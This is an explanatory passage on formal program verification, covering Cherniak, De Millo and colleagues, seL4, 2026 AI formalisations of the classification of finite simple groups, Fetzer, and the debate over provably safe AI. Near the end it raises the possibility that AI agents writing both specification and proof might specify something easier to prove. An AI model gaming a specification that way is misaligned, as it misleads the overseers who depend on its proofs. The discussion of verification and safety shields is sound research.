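Undecidability also implies that, for any fixed set of sound axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If every safe program had a proof of safety, a computer could search for a proof and an unsafe run at the same time and would always find one of them. This search would decide whether any given program is safe, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

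But engineers can choose which program to use, and if they can't find a proof for one, they can rewrite it until they can. For example, they can allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, which guarantees that the program halts. Barwise points out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that programs are easier to verify when programmers plan for a proof from the start. Nobody writes a neural network's weights this way, which is one reason to put a small, provable program around the network.

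### Cherniak's argument about the mind

Cherniak's argument does not depend on undecidability. He claimed that a program for a whole human mind would be so big and so badly organised that nobody could establish that it was correct. He began by estimating its size:

| Part of the mind | Elements |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
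| Goals | 100,000 |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 |
| Movement skills | 200,000 |
| Total | about 3 million |

The largest figure comes from supposing that a person learns something new every minute. A life of 70 years has about 36 million minutes. If people sleep without dreaming for a third of them and forget nine-tenths of the rest, over two million memories remain. Cherniak also checked that the brain had room. If ten million elements shared a fifth of the synapses in the cortex, each would get about a million.

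These are rough guesses, and he allowed that they could be off by a factor of 100. He also cited studies that found about one bug per 100 statements, even in properly tested software. If each element takes 100 statements, a program for three million elements would contain about three million bugs.

Size alone would not make the program impossible to check. A computer's memory is also enormous, but engineers can test its parts separately because they hardly affect each other. Cherniak thought a mind differs from computer memory in three ways.

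*It is holistic.* A belief can affect almost any other belief, so an error can spread. Cherniak noted that people limit the damage by keeping beliefs in compartments and not drawing every conclusion that follows from them. He compared these habits to fault-tolerant design, though philosophers usually treat them as lapses in rationality.

Human reasoning is approximate because exact reasoning takes too long, as the truth-table calculation showed. People use quick methods that are sometimes wrong, so a verifier has to show that a method is right often enough on the problems that matter. Which problems matter depends on people's goals, and nobody has a precise description of those goals.

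*The mind is inelegant.* Evolution may have assembled it from many special-purpose tricks. Each trick would need its own proof, whereas a proof about a few general principles can cover many cases.

Cherniak concluded that even if Martians gave us the correct program for the human mind, we would be unable to tell that it was correct. He did not claim that such a program couldn't exist, and he limited his conclusion to programs structured like a human mind. He left open that a simpler program might behave just as intelligently, and he thought small parts that engineers can isolate should be easier to manage.

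His argument therefore doesn't apply to the cruise-control agent or to an ACT-R model with 40 rules. His standard of correctness is also unusually demanding, because the program must match the mind completely, including its mistakes. Checking only whether a robot ever drives at a closed door requires much less proof.

Large language models fit Cherniak's description better than anything that existed in 1988. They are huge, their parts are entangled, their answers are approximate, and nobody has found a short set of principles behind them. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will soon verify everything such a model does, but it is a much weaker objection to verifying a shield around the model, because a shield is the kind of isolated part he thought people could manage.

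### Proofs that nobody reads

A proof about a large program may itself be too long to trust. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues. If they find it interesting, they read it, restate it, generalise it and use it, and in doing so they find errors. This process can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw.

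Proofs about programs get no such attention, because even a small program can need dozens of pages of routine steps that nobody wants to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still wouldn't know how dependable the program was, or what would happen outside the conditions the proof covered. They considered fully automatic verifiers "out of the question". They thought that even if someone built one, it would never report a real program as verified, because any sufficiently large and complex thing people make is imperfect. They also saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a change to even one line of the program.

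Cherniak had the same worry about the length of proofs. Before people could trust a program, they would have to trust a proof that was even harder to manage than the program. He pointed to a proof in group theory that Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* describes as 15,000 pages long.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, reply that a computer can check proofs so that people don't have to read them. People already trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. Checking that each step of a proof follows a rule is similarly routine, and computers are very good at it. The checking program can be small even when a proof is enormous, and the same program can check every proof, so people have one program to examine carefully instead of thousands of proofs. Asperti and colleagues agree that mathematics and programming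 are social activities, but they think formal proof can support them.

Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that the 1979 paper was still controversial forty years later, when an editor chose it for a collection of classic computer science papers.

### Verified software and its price

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues could say that nobody had verified a single working system. Two later projects changed that.

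seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central program that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines in Isabelle and 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Xavier Leroy proved that the machine code behaves as the original program requires. By 2009 the project had taken three person-years and about 42,000 lines in the theorem prover Coq.

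Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, cites a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, but only in the unproved parts. De Millo and colleagues thought verification would never produce this kind of evidence. Hardly anyone has read these proofs, but people have reason to trust them because the software has held up where the proofs apply.

The labor required was still a serious objection. At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and nobody would spend that much effort on software that changes every week.

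### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

Cherniak's example of an unmanageable proof was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles. In a discussion among users of the proof language Lean (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one contributor said the proof was so long that it was hopeless for people to formalise it, but thought that AI might soon do so.

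In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete formalization in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. The company's staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, checked every logical step.

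Other recent projects show how much faster formalisation has become. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. An AI system from a team led by Tsinghua University researchers formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

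Axiom's agents wrote an average of 1.8 million lines a day, about nine times the length of the whole seL4 proof. The comparison is loose because the languages differ and AI agents may write longer proofs than people do. Proofs about programs also raise different problems from proofs about groups. Even so, the projects undermine the idea that a proof can be too long to produce or check.

They also weaken the case for relying on readers. Axiom found 34 places where its proof had to depart significantly from the published one. The most serious, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), arose because a claim in Walter's 1986 proof is false for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the argument with a new theorem. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described had not corrected the error in 40 years.

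The size of Cherniak's program also looks less daunting now. The Lean version has 2.05 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), close to his three million elements. Its parts depend on each other too. The Tsinghua team's smaller project has 30,298 declarations with 186,187 dependencies between them, and the longest chain has 458 levels. But each declaration has an exact meaning, so a proof can use a theorem without examining that theorem's proof. The elements of a mind have no such exact statements, so this part of Cherniak's argument still holds.

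### What cheap proofs leave to people

Someone still has to read the statement that the agents proved. The classification's main statement is short: every finite simple group belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions. The definitions behind it take longer to read, but mathematicians have agreed on them for decades. Software specifications can be far harder to read. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay. A proof that a program follows such a specification is only as useful as the specification, and many cognitive systems have no specification. If AI agents write the specification as well as the proof, people must also check that the agents have not specified something easier to prove.

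Reducing the work of proof helps more with software that changes. If agents can repair a proof in hours, engineers can verify a program again after each change. The same could apply to a system that learns, provided that its new version is safe, a proof of this exists, and the agents can find it.

De Millo and colleagues also warned that people build less protection into a system when they believe it can't fail. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected none. If proofs become easier to produce, designers could be more tempted to leave out such protection. The Mars rover's monitor was useful because its designers had expected that the assumptions behind their proof might fail.

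### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical machine. Its behaviour depends on circuits that can overheat or break. Knowledge of circuits comes from observation and is never certain, so he concluded that a proof could never guarantee how a program would perform.

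Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a very short refutation of the claim that nobody can verify any program. If a specification is true whatever happens, such as "the robot moves or it does not move", logic alone proves that every program meets it, on any machine. But this does not refute Fetzer's main point, because no customer wants a specification like that.

Barwise gives a better answer, which is that verification is a branch of applied mathematics, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the match between the mathematical model and the thing it describes. The same is true when an engineer calculates the load on a bridge, and nobody thinks such calculations are pointless. Barwise thought computers were easier to model than most physical things, because people design them and know how they work.

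Paulson similarly argues that Fetzer's point counts only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. The people who verified seL4 still test it. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, how fast the kernel runs, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what its users expect, which is validation.

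In a later summary of the debate, Fetzer (1990) distinguished between treating a proof as an absolute guarantee and treating it as inconclusive evidence about performance. Almost everyone can accept the second view, so little of the original disagreement remains.

The computer is the easy part of a cognitive system to model. Barwise warned that a proof about the whole system also needs a model of its surroundings and its users, including what those users believe and want. Many faults come from situations that nobody anticipated, and a more reliable proof does not prevent them. One example is the driver in Ferrando and colleagues' simulator who accelerated when it was unsafe.

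### The dispute over proving AI systems safe

The same disagreement has returned in debates about advanced AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people could safely use the work of an AI system they don't understand if the system supplied a proof that its work meets a specification and a simple, trusted program checked the proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote that a guarantee of safety would need a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system will meet the specification.

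Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that nobody has models of the physical world good enough to support such proofs about the most serious dangers. Living things are especially hard to model.

The mathematical results of 2026 support Tegmark and Omohundro on one point, since AI agents can now write very long proofs that a small program can check. The results do not address Dickson's objection, because a theorem about groups needs no model of the physical world. Whether engineers can prove a property of a physical system therefore depends on what that property requires them to model. They need a model of a hospital robot's brakes and sensors, which they can test, to prove that it always stops before a closed door, but they would also need a model of the patient to prove that it never harms one.
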